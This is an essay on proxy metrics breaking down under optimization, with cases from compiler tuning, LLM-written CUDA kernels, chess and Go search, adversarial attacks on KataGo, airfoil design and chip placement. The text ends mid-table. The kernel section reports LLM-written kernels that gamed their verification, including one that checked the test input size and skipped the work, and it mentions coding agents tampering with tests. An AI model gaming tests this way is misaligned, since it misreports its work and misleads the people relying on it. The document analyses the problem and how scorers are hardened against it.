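*Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes a later system that uses a similar loop to search a larger set of programs. In a test on 5,000 programs held out from training, the system's cost model ordered 85% of pairs correctly, and about 19 of the 30 programs it rated fastest were among the true fastest 30. Picking 30 programs at random would find 0.2 of them on average. The model's first choice could therefore easily be wrong, but its top 30 almost certainly contained some very fast programs, which is why it helps to time a batch.

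Here is an invented example. Suppose the current program takes 10 milliseconds, and we can afford to time three new versions out of a thousand. The model rates these four highest:

| Version | Predicted time | Real time | Timed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.0 ms | 12.0 ms | yes |
| B | 5.0 ms | 6.1 ms | yes |
| C | 5.5 ms | 5.8 ms | yes |
| D | 6.0 ms | 5.2 ms | no |

Version A uses very large tiles. The model was trained only on small tiles, where larger was always better, so it doesn't predict that A's tiles will overflow the fast memory. If we relied on the model alone, we would install A, which is 20% slower than the current program, and the result would be a reversal. Based on the timings, we install C instead, which takes 42% less time than the current program. A small shortfall remains because we miss D. Retraining on A's timing should make the model predict that such large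 tiles are slow, and we may then time D in the next round.

If we also time the current program, this procedure can't return anything slower, apart from noise in the timings. The result also can't get worse as the search goes on. If the search finds more and more versions that the model wrongly predicts will be fast, we only waste time running them.

AutoTVM made whole neural networks run 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as they did with existing software, much of which relied on hand-tuned libraries. Ansor made networks run up to 3.8 times as fast as the best alternative on an Intel processor, 2.6 times on an ARM processor and 1.7 times on an Nvidia GPU. In most cases, the gains leveled off within 1,000 timings per task. A better proxy also reduces the number of timings needed. Ansor matched AutoTVM's result on the language model BERT after 496 timings, compared with 6,220 for AutoTVM. *Toward Compiler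 World Models* (2026) reports results comparable to Ansor's with a tenth as many timings.

The timing step catches programs that the model scores too high, but not those it scores too low, because nobody times them. Zheng and colleagues tested a variant of Ansor that used the cost model to discard incomplete programs. The model was trained only on complete programs, and its comparisons were close to chance when very little of a program was in place. The variant discarded many incomplete programs that would have been fast when finished, and its final result was clearly worse than Ansor's.

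### AlphaEvolve

AutoTVM and Ansor can only rearrange a computation in ways that leave its result unchanged, so the scorer only has to judge how fast each candidate runs. A large language model can write any code, so it can find improvements outside a fixed set of rearrangements, but it can also write incorrect programs. The scorer then has to check correctness as well as speed.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* introduced a system of this kind, built on Gemini models. An engineer supplies an initial program and an evaluator that scores programs, and the language model proposes changes. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system compiles and scores each new program and returns only the top-ranked correct ones to the database from which later rounds start.

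*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) summarizes two of AlphaEvolve's practical results. The system wrote a new rule for rating machines in Google's data centers when assigning jobs, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also found a better rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix multiplication kernel (a small program that runs on the accelerator chip) used to train Gemini. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average.

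These figures come from Google, and outsiders can't easily check them. But Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year later, states that the company has since deployed algorithms from the system in critical parts of its infrastructure. If the scheduling rule had only scored well in the evaluator, Google would probably have noticed when it used the rule in its data centers.

Both tasks also resembled AutoTVM's. A poor rule for tile sizes makes a multiplication slow but doesn't make the answer wrong. The language model could write the rule in many ways, but it had little opportunity to score well without doing the work.

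People still had to supervise the scores in some other uses of AlphaEvolve. One group had it generate about 2,500 designs for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their routine. They began with a small run, found that results on held-out measures lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimizing, and worked out why before starting a larger one. They also had the evaluator average over several random seeds, which makes it harder for a design to score well by luck.

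### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer. This system used language models to rewrite operations from PyTorch, a neural network library, as CUDA kernels, which run on Nvidia's GPUs. It then kept modifying the kernels to make them faster. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

Outside engineers tried and failed to confirm these speed-ups. Sakana then admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that such a system can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". A flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let some kernels avoid the correctness check, so they were credited for their speed without having to produce correct results.

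A search can find such a flaw without any intent to cheat. Suppose one kernel in a thousand skips most of the work but still passes the check, so it appears fifty times as fast. A search through ten kernels has about a 1% chance of including one. A search through ten thousand will almost certainly include one, and it will rank first. In this case, more optimization makes the result worse, even though every correct kernel was scored correctly.

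When AutoTVM's model wrongly predicts that a program will be fast, timing the program exposes the error. But the CUDA Engineer's error was in the measurement itself, and the system had no later step that could expose it, so outsiders had to.

Sakana's researchers later tested an improved version of their system on 200 of the 250 kernel-writing tasks in KernelBench, a public collection (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speed-up was 3.13 times on all 200 tasks, but only 1.49 times after they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels on the flawed tasks had shown fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The evaluation organization METR had already found problems with about 40 of KernelBench's tasks, such as tests whose correct output barely changes from one input to the next.

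Some of the measured gain was fake, but the real gain was still substantial. The average greatly overstated it, and the kernels with the highest scores often didn't work.

### How researchers hardened the scorers

Lange and colleagues built a benchmark that tests each kernel on several kinds of input and times it in more than one way. Their system achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5 times on it. To reduce GPU testing, they also filter the kernels first. Language models write the kernels, other language models check them for errors, and only the four most promising of every eight are compiled and timed. In their tests, the checkers were right 73% to 82% of the time, which is too unreliable for a final test but good enough for choosing which kernels to time.

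*Kevin* (2025), which describes a language model trained on KernelBench tasks, fixes a flaw that let a kernel pass after doing only part of its work, because correct results from an earlier reference run were still in memory. It also enlarges many of the test inputs, because with small inputs much of the measured time was spent launching the kernel rather than running it.

The most thorough recent check, *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026), tested seven leading language models on KernelBench, keeping the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each task. By the usual method, kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. After two corrections, that average fell to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch.

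One correction by Zhang and colleagues was a hidden set of tests. The usual tests use only input numbers between 0 and 1, and the hidden tests triple these numbers, divide them by a hundred or make them negative. One task is to implement ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test input's size and returned the input unchanged. Since the usual tests contain no negative numbers, the kernel passed them, with a reported speed-up of 374 times. This one result raises a geometric mean over 100 tasks by about 6%.

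The other correction concerned the comparison with PyTorch. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special circuits for matrix multiplication, which PyTorch can use after a one-line change of settings, with negligible loss of accuracy. The usual method left this setting off, so a kernel that used the circuits looked impressive, although any PyTorch user could have had the same speed by turning it on.

The second correction, the fairer comparison, caused most of the fall. On tasks that combine several operations, it reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests had a larger effect, lowering the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the fairer comparison brought it to 0.90. Cheating therefore doesn't explain the whole drop from 1.43 to 0.88, because a slow baseline also makes honestly written kernels look good.

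Zhang and colleagues report that the hidden tests affected 11.6% of problems, and describe these as cases where models exploited the narrow range of inputs. Some may be ordinary bugs, since tripling the inputs can also cause numerical errors in an honest attempt at a kernel.

Despite the average of 0.88, GPT-5.5's best kernel beat PyTorch on 52% of the single operations and 65% of the combined ones. A user who times both versions and keeps the faster one, as AutoTVM would, still gains speed. The results are bad only for someone who replaces PyTorch everywhere based on the average.

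The exploits took strikingly little searching to produce. AutoTVM's model may score 64,000 programs in one round, and its typical mistake is a program that turns out slow. GPT-5.5 had five attempts at each task, without feedback between them, yet it wrote a kernel that fitted the test instead of the task, much as coding agents sometimes tamper with the software tests they have to pass. AutoTVM's search was far stronger if we measure optimization strength by the number of candidates. The results differed because a language model can write code that responds to the test itself, and AutoTVM has no way to express such a program.

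The hardened scorer still omits some of what users want besides speed, such as low memory use. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more peak memory than PyTorch, which can crash a program on a busy GPU. Zhang and colleagues now report memory use alongside speed. Their hidden tests may also become less informative, like other reused test sets, because the code is now public and developers can train models on the tests.

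## Evaluation functions in chess and Go

A chess program has much the same problem as a compiler. It has to choose a move without following every continuation to the end of the game, because the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length. So it looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that turns a position into a number. The simplest kind adds up the program's pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts the opponent's total.

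The evaluation function's score is a proxy for the chance of winning. The true goal is to win, and the rules determine the result of every game. Programmers can therefore check a program against the true goal exactly and easily, by playing thousands of games between two versions and counting the results. The program can't use that check while it is choosing a move.

### Looking three moves ahead

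The basic search method is minimax. As *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) explains, the program treats the scores of the last positions it looks at as final results of the game. It assumes that both sides play as well as possible, so it picks the move with the highest score on its own turns and expects the opponent to pick the move with the lowest.

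In an invented example, a program has three sensible options, and its evaluation function counts pieces and adds 0.3 for a safe king. Each player's turn counts as one move.

| Option | Score after 1 move | Score after 2 moves | Score after 3 moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take a defended pawn with the queen | +1 | −8 | −8 |
| Castle (move the king to safety) | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Attack the king and a rook with a knight | 0 | 0 | +5 |

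If the program looks one move ahead, it takes the pawn. If it looks two moves ahead, it finds that taking the pawn would lose its queen, so it castles instead. If it looks three moves ahead, it finds a check that forces the opponent to move the king, after which the knight can take the rook. The program plays much better with deeper search, even though its evaluation function is the same crude count of pieces throughout.

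However, a deeper search also compares many more positions, which gives it more chances to find one that the evaluation function rates too highly.

### The prediction that deeper search would hurt

Around 1980, the computer scientists Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently showed that in some simple models of games, searching deeper with an imperfect evaluation function makes play worse. Researchers call this effect pathology. Judea Pearl analyzed it further in 1983.

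Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, demonstrated the pathology in a game that Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each holding a random 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. If that square holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. A reasonable evaluation function for that player is the number of 1s still on the board.

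On a 128-by-128 board, the game lasts 14 moves. Nau calculated how often minimax picks the right first move when one option wins and the other loses. It is right 60.1% of the time when it looks one move ahead and 50.1% when it looks twelve moves ahead, which is about the same as choosing at random. Only a search deep enough to settle the outcome is right every time.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every position is either won or lost for the player to move, each turn offers two moves, and the evaluation function misjudges 5% of positions at random. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The chance of misjudging at least one of those two positions is almost 10%, and when that happens, minimax scores the lost position as won. Won positions are easier to recognize, but not by enough to compensate. If the game is balanced and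 the values of neighboring positions are unrelated, the program misjudges the current position about 11% of the time after a four-move search and 20% after an eight-move search.

Minimax takes the highest and lowest of many estimates as though they were true values. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) calls this "a cardinal sin of statistics", but acknowledges that many successful programs do it.

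### Why chess programs escape it

Pathology occurs in Pearl's game even though the evaluation function becomes more accurate near the end of the game, which gives deeper searches better scores. With two moves left after the choice, counting 1s identifies the better of two positions 94.7% of the time. The twelve-move search relied on scores of this quality and did no better than chance.

Nau suspected that the important difference was that neighboring chess positions resemble each other. A player who is a queen ahead will usually still be far ahead whatever the next move is. In Pearl's game, the two halves of a board are unrelated.

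To test this, Nau kept the moves, the winning condition and the evaluation function, and changed only how the squares get their values. He gave every branch in the tree of possible moves a random +1 or −1, and put a 1 in a final square if the branches leading to it added up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history then tend to have similar values. These are the percentages of correct choices 14 moves from the end, with the second game simulated 3,200 times:

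| Moves searched | Pearl's game | Game with related positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

Stronger search therefore made the same evaluation function perform worse in the first game and better in the second. A likely reason is that a player in a strong position in the second game usually has several good continuations, so misjudging one of them doesn't change the overall evaluation.

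Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) argue in *Why Minimax Works* that pathology disappears if errors are less probable in deeper searches, and that game trees need no other special property. Their claim and Nau's result for Pearl's game, which seem to conflict, are compatible if errors have to shrink faster than minimax multiplies them. In the calculation above, small errors grow by about 24% per move, so the evaluation function's error rate would have to fall by about 19% per move to cancel this out. In Pearl's game it falls from 39.9% to 5.3% over eleven moves, or about 17% per move. The comparison is rough because the two error rates measure slightly different things, but it suggests that the evaluation function in Pearl's game did improve, though too slowly to offset the growth of errors under minimax.

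Many of the early models also allowed only wins and losses. *Is real-valued minimax pathological?* (2006) used a model in which positions can be better or worse by any amount, as they appear to be in chess. Deeper search did not cause pathology in that model.

The choice of evaluation function also matters. Nau suspected that most reasonable evaluation functions would fail in Pearl's game, but *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* reports a new one that removed the pathology. Three decades after the pathology was discovered, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, still described it as an open question which combinations of factors matter most.

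The early theorists correctly identified a way that strong optimization can ruin a proxy, and their proofs were sound for their models. Whether this happens in a given game depends on how errors are distributed among the positions. It mostly doesn't happen in chess, but in some machine translation systems deeper search makes the output worse.

### Playing strength and thinking time

*Research Re* (2024) cites several studies that found that deeper search correlated strongly with better play. Nau noted in 1982 that the most successful chess programs searched as deeply as they could, even if this required a faster and less accurate evaluation function. These programs optimized a worse proxy more strongly and won more games.

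Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs today, is far stronger than human players. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, humans can't draw or win enough games against it to allow an accurate rating.

Much of the public evidence on Stockfish's search comes from hobbyists. One hobbyist report, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, gives results from more than 110,000 games played with different limits on how many positions the programs could examine per move. It estimates that Stockfish needs fewer than 1,000 positions per move to beat a good club player and fewer than 100,000, which take a fraction of a second on a modern PC, to beat a top human.

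Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player who is D points stronger than an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game on average, where a draw counts as half a point. In *Doubling of time control*, a forum thread from 2016, participants discuss how much a program gains from twice as much thinking time. The first doubling added 144 Elo points and the second 133. By the formula, the program would score about 70% against a copy with half its time after the first doubling, and 68% after the second.

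The gains shrink as the limit on positions per move rises. In the test with 110,000 games, the curve almost flattens at the highest limits, although only a few hundred games reached 256 million positions per move. The computer-chess site rebel13.nl reports the same diminishing returns when Stockfish 9 plays against itself.

Diminishing returns are not over-optimization, because the win rate doesn't fall. We should also expect them if the program is approaching perfect play, because no amount of search can beat an opponent who makes no mistakes.

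At normal thinking times, search still matters a great deal. Stockfish divides its effort when users ask for its five best moves instead of only the best one. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements on Stockfish, reports that this weakens version 15.1 by about 235 Elo points, which means it would score only about 21% against the normal program.

If both players in these matches use the same evaluation function, they share its errors. If the function badly misjudges some unusual kind of position, neither player will deliberately steer toward it to exploit the other's mistake, because both misjudge it in the same way. The results are exact, but they cover only the games that such players produce.

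### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players place stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The strongest Go programs learn their evaluation functions. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* observes that handwritten ones never reached a high level of play.

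KataGo, a free program published in 2019, learned from games against itself. One part of its neural network suggests moves, and another estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Developers trained the second part to predict who had won each practice game, which fitted the proxy directly to the true goal. To choose a move, KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves in more depth than others. Developers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines.

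Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

Their first attack caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Against a version of KataGo with a rule that forbade passing at such moments, the attack lost all 1,000 games.

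Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched version. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. The attack also worked with the patch switched off:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

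Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on an expensive home computer. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Even so, the results clearly show that about 2,400 times as much search helped but did not solve the problem.

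The attacker loses to human amateurs, so Wang and colleagues could tell that it had found a specific weakness in KataGo instead of becoming a stronger player.

The proxy, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning, stayed above 99% for most of a typical game that KataGo lost. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring.

KataGo's failure against the attacker resembles the adversarial mechanism in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, because the attacker's training was a search for positions that KataGo overrated and that the attacker could reach in a game. It is not the pathology that Nau described, because more search still improved KataGo's results, even against the attacker.

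Every practice game in KataGo's training ended with a known winner, which in one sense gave the training a perfect ground-truth check. But both sides in those games had the same blind spot, so the games contained too few rings of stones under attack to correct it. Ordinary use didn't expose it either. Wang and colleagues note that professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years without, to the researchers' knowledge, exploiting these weaknesses.

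KataGo's evaluation function probably remained an excellent proxy for people who use it to study ordinary games. The final attack, however, worked poorly against a much earlier and weaker version of KataGo, so more training had made KataGo's results against this one attacker worse, which looks like a reversal. The earlier version had other weaknesses, so it was not safe in general.

People can use the attack too. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose. Variants of the attack have also beaten other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

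### Defenses and new attacks

After the weakness became public, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon won none of 50 games against the retrained program, even when KataGo used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the new versions. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% when KataGo used 100,000, again by capturing a ring, though in a slightly different way.

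In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger defenses would hold. They attacked later versions of KataGo, whose training included many more such positions. They also alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. To check whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

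For each defended program, they trained new attackers:

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks captured rings of stones. Humans find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to stop one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues think learning from self-play is a likely remaining cause, since an opponent that plays the same way gives a program little incentive to explore such positions.

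They also found an unrelated weakness. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no gain, in a position where the rules then forbade it to recapture.

The effect of extra search varied a lot between attacks. One attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits against the program that had gone through nine rounds of defense. When Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against the same program at 4,096 visits, its win rate leveled off at 4%. The attack that gave away two stones also worked less well against deeper search. Programs that search more deeply are therefore less vulnerable than win rates at low visit counts suggest, although some ring attacks remained effective at 65,536 visits.

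The defenses increased the computing power needed for an attack, but attackers still needed much less than had gone into the programs they beat. The attacker that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits used about a quarter of the computing power that had gone into the defended program, and the one that won 81% at 512 visits used less than a twentieth.

Go should favor the defender. The best programs are far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and people can quickly teach a beginner to avoid the ring attack. But KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents didn't make it reliable against one that was searching for its errors. Tseng and colleagues found that training against any fixed attack was effective and took little computing power, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo robust. Finding the attacks was slow,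 however, and over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

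## Airfoil drag and chip wire length as design metrics

The program that optimizes a wing can exploit weaknesses in the proxy even though the wing, unlike KataGo, has no opponent searching for its weaknesses.

The usual proxy in airfoil design is computed drag. Drag is air resistance, so reducing it saves fuel. Engineers can't build and fly thousands of wings, so they simulate the airflow around an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, and compute its drag at a design condition such as cruising speed.

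This number is a proxy for the true goal in two ways. Simulated drag stands in for real drag, and drag at the design condition stands in for drag in all the conditions the aircraft will fly in. The simulation can be accurate even when the design condition is a bad choice.

### Airfoils with bumps

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (1998), Mark Drela, an engineer at MIT, tested what happens when the optimization program has many ways to change an airfoil's shape. He started from the DAE-11, which he had designed with older methods in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus.

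The design condition was a lift coefficient of 1.25, and Drela expected the aircraft to fly at lift coefficients from 1.0 to 1.5. An aircraft of a given weight needs a higher lift coefficient when it flies more slowly, so its top speed would be about 22% above its lowest.

When Drela put no limits on the shape, the program made the airfoil too thin to build. He then constrained the thickness at two places, the angles of the front and back edges, and the airfoil's tendency to pitch nose-down. With 40 free shape parameters, the computed drag at the design condition fell by 13%.

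However, the range of lift coefficients with lower drag shrank almost to zero as Drela added parameters. By his account, the airfoils got considerably worse in practice as the optimization got stronger, and ended up worse than the DAE-11.

The cause was a small bump that the program added to the wing's surface. On a slow wing like this one, the smooth layer of air near the surface separates from it, turns turbulent and reattaches further back, with a bubble of stagnant air underneath. Mixing at the back of the bubble causes drag. The bump filled the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift coefficients, the air separated from the bump and formed an even larger bubble. At higher ones, drag rose quickly and the wing soon stalled.

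Drela then minimized a weighted average of the drag at two lift coefficients, 1.0 and 1.5. The resulting airfoil had two bumps and was still worse in practice than the DAE-11, though by less. Using six lift coefficients produced an airfoil with six bumps. Apart from the bumps, this airfoil seemed slightly better than the DAE-11 over part of the range, but it would have been hard to build.

Optimizing for more conditions helped more with the RAE-2822, a well-known airfoil for speeds close to that of sound. Optimizing it only at Mach 0.74 (74% of the speed of sound) cut drag at that speed by 37% but raised it considerably at lower speeds. Optimizing it at four speeds between Mach 0.68 and 0.76 produced an airfoil that looked like a real improvement on the original, though it still had slight bumps and a rather thin back edge.

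These bumps are a form of overfitting in which the flight conditions play the role of training examples. Drela suggests that the number of conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of shape parameters, because more parameters let the program shape finer details. Large neural networks seem to be an exception, as double descent shows. A likely reason is that once a network fits every training example, a stranger fit would barely lower its training loss, while each bump on the airfoil lowers the computed drag a little more.

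### More conditions, fewer shapes

An obvious remedy is to include more conditions. *Airfoil Optimization Using Practical Aerodynamic Design Requirements* describes a design problem with 18 conditions, and one of its methods sets explicit limits on performance outside normal operation. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* minimizes drag at one speed and caps it at another. The resulting airfoils had low drag at the design speed and no increase in drag at lower speeds.

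Engineers can also restrict the shape by using fewer parameters or limiting how sharply the surface may curve. But nobody knows the right limits in advance, and limits that are too tight may rule out the best designs.

In practice, engineers examine the result, identify what is wrong and change the problem they give the optimizer. For the RAE-2822 airfoil, Drela first fixed the thickness at a single point. The program cut drag by 40%, but it thinned the wing elsewhere, where it needs room for its supporting structure. He then replaced the thickness constraint with a limit on how much the whole structure would strain when the wing bends. Drela therefore still calls airfoil design "cut-and-try", except that engineers now revise the problem statement instead of the shape. Research on less fragile optimization continues, for example in *Robust Airfoil Design Optimization via a Bilevel Model-Based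 Methodology* (2026).

### One trust-region step

Each extra condition requires more simulations, and accurate simulations are slow. Engineers therefore often optimize a cheaper model and check it against an accurate one. Trust-region methods, some of which *Exploring Multi-Fidelity Aeroelastic Tailoring* (2024) reviews, limit how far the design can move between checks. A typical step works like this:

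1. Adjust the cheap model so that it agrees with the accurate simulation at the current shape, both on the drag and on how small changes in shape affect it.
2. Within the allowed distance from the current shape, find the shape with the lowest predicted drag.
3. Run the accurate simulation on that shape.
4. If the drag rose, keep the old shape and shrink the allowed distance. If it fell, adopt the new shape, and allow a longer step next time if the prediction was good.

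In an invented example, the current airfoil has a drag of 100 units, and the program may move any point on its surface by up to 4 millimeters.

| Allowed change | Predicted drag | Accurate drag | Error | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 mm | 90 | 102 | 12 | Reject, halve the distance |
| 2 mm | 95 | 98 | 3 | Accept |

If the engineers had relied on the approximate model, they would have chosen the first shape and increased the drag. Halving the distance from the current shape halved the predicted gain, from 10 to 5, but cut the error to a quarter. The error fell faster because both models give the same drag and slope at the current shape, so for small changes the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. A short enough step will therefore lower the drag in the accurate model, unless no small change can lower it.

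*An augmented Lagrangian trust-region method with inexact gradient evaluations* (2024) applies a method of this kind to an airfoil whose shape depends on 18 control points. The accurate simulation filters out designs that the faster model scores too highly, as the timing step does in compiler tuning.

A trust region would not have prevented Drela's bumps, though. He used his full simulation throughout, and in it each bump lowered the drag at the conditions he had chosen.

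### Wire length and finished chips

Chip designers wait longer to see the results of a decision. They first place the macros, which are large blocks such as memories, and then the far more numerous standard cells. Software then distributes the clock signal and routes the wires. Designers can measure the chip's power consumption, area and timing (whether every signal arrives within a clock cycle) only after these steps.

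Placement programs therefore optimize proxies they can compute early, mainly wire length and congestion. To estimate wire length, a program draws the smallest rectangle around each group of pins that need connecting, then adds the rectangle's width and height. Pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) give an estimate of 3 + 4 = 7. Congestion measures how densely wires are packed in a region. High congestion can force wires to take detours or make the chip impossible to wire.

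Shorter wires generally use less power and carry signals faster. But the clock speed depends on the slowest path, which total wire length doesn't measure. Suppose three paths have lengths of 4, 4 and 4 in one layout and 1, 1 and 7 in another. The second layout has 25% less wire but probably needs a slower clock.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, measured how much this matters. Their benchmark, ChiPBench, contains 20 circuits and carries each layout through to the final metrics. They compared six AI-based placement programs with the standard one in OpenROAD, a free design tool.

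Five of the six programs shortened the estimated wiring between macros, by 14% to 35% on average. Yet the chips from all six used slightly more power than OpenROAD's, by 1% to 6%, and had a worse slowest path. WireMask-EA, which produced the shortest macro wiring, ended with 10% more wire on the finished chip.

The rectangle estimate for all components, computed after the cells are in place, tracked the final wire length very closely. The estimate for macros alone tracked it only weakly. The final wire length was itself only weakly related to timing, as the results for one processor circuit illustrate. All figures are relative to OpenROAD, and the last column adds up how late the signals arrive:

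| Program | Wire length | Power | Area | Total lateness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDMP | −17% | −3% | −2% | 3.2 times as much |
| WireMask-EA | −4% | +3% | −1% | 0.55 times as much |
| MaskPlace | +15% | +4% | +1% | 0.41 times as much |

AutoDMP had the shortest wires of all seven programs and the worst timing, while MaskPlace had the longest wires and the best timing. Wang and colleagues explain that the software added fewer buffers, small circuits that strengthen a signal, to AutoDMP's layout when repairing the timing. This saved power and area but left some paths slow.

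The comparison shows that choosing the layout with the least wire would have been a bad way to get a fast chip. Because it compares different programs, it doesn't show what would happen if one program minimized wire length increasingly hard.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their chip placement program had produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts on all key metrics. The program, later named AlphaChip, places macros one at a time and uses reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score. The score is a "proxy cost", a weighted sum of estimated wire length, density and congestion.

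*The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) argued that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and keeps mostly the good ones. Markov relied on two other evaluations, one from inside Google and one from the University of California, San Diego.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They wrote that Markov had co-authored the internal evaluation without disclosing it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. They also objected that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training (practice on earlier chips), used far less computing power, stopped training too soon and tested on outdated chip technologies. The ACM, which published a later version of Markov's article, has since added a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures.

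Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind study inside Google. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks from Google's TPU chips by their final metrics, without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google later used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs. *Nature* investigated the paper and upheld it.

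Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) answered the objections in a version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that a journal accepted in December 2025. They started from Google's own pre-trained model, used about ten times as many data-collecting processes as before, trained for twice the suggested time and added 7-nanometer technologies. On large circuits, human experts still beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

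The comparison with annealing was more mixed. Annealing reached a better proxy cost in six of nine cases and used less wire in seven, but AlphaChip had better total timing in six. On one large circuit, AlphaChip needed about 24 times as much computation as annealing.

Outsiders still can't check Google's strongest evidence. Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public benchmarks but did not get them. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (October 2026) reported that AlphaChip had been used for four generations of TPUs and by some outside companies. AlphaChip's creators now run a chip design startup.

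I think both sets of results could be right. Google's engineers judged finished layouts by their final metrics and could reject bad ones, so AlphaChip may have been useful to them even if its proxy was poor. Its layouts were good enough to manufacture in real chips, but annealing or a commercial program might have done as well or better.

### How little the proxy cost reveals about timing

Cheng and colleagues tested the proxy on 30 AlphaChip layouts of one circuit, all with fairly low proxy costs, by measuring how well these costs ranked the finished results. Based on Kendall's tau, the proxy cost put about 70% of layout pairs in the right order for wire length, 66% for power, and about 55% for total timing. Guessing would give 50%.

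Goldie and colleagues describe the correlations in the San Diego group's earlier study as weak but positive. The description also fits the new figures for wire length and power. The test also leaves out bad layouts, which might be easy to identify by their proxy cost.

But strong optimization mostly involves choosing among good layouts, and among those the proxy barely predicts timing. In nine training runs on the same circuit, the proxy varied by about 3%, while total lateness varied almost sixfold. Lowering the proxy by another 1% would have done little to improve timing.

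On a larger circuit, the proxy was misleading:

| Layout | Proxy cost | Wire on the finished chip | Total lateness |
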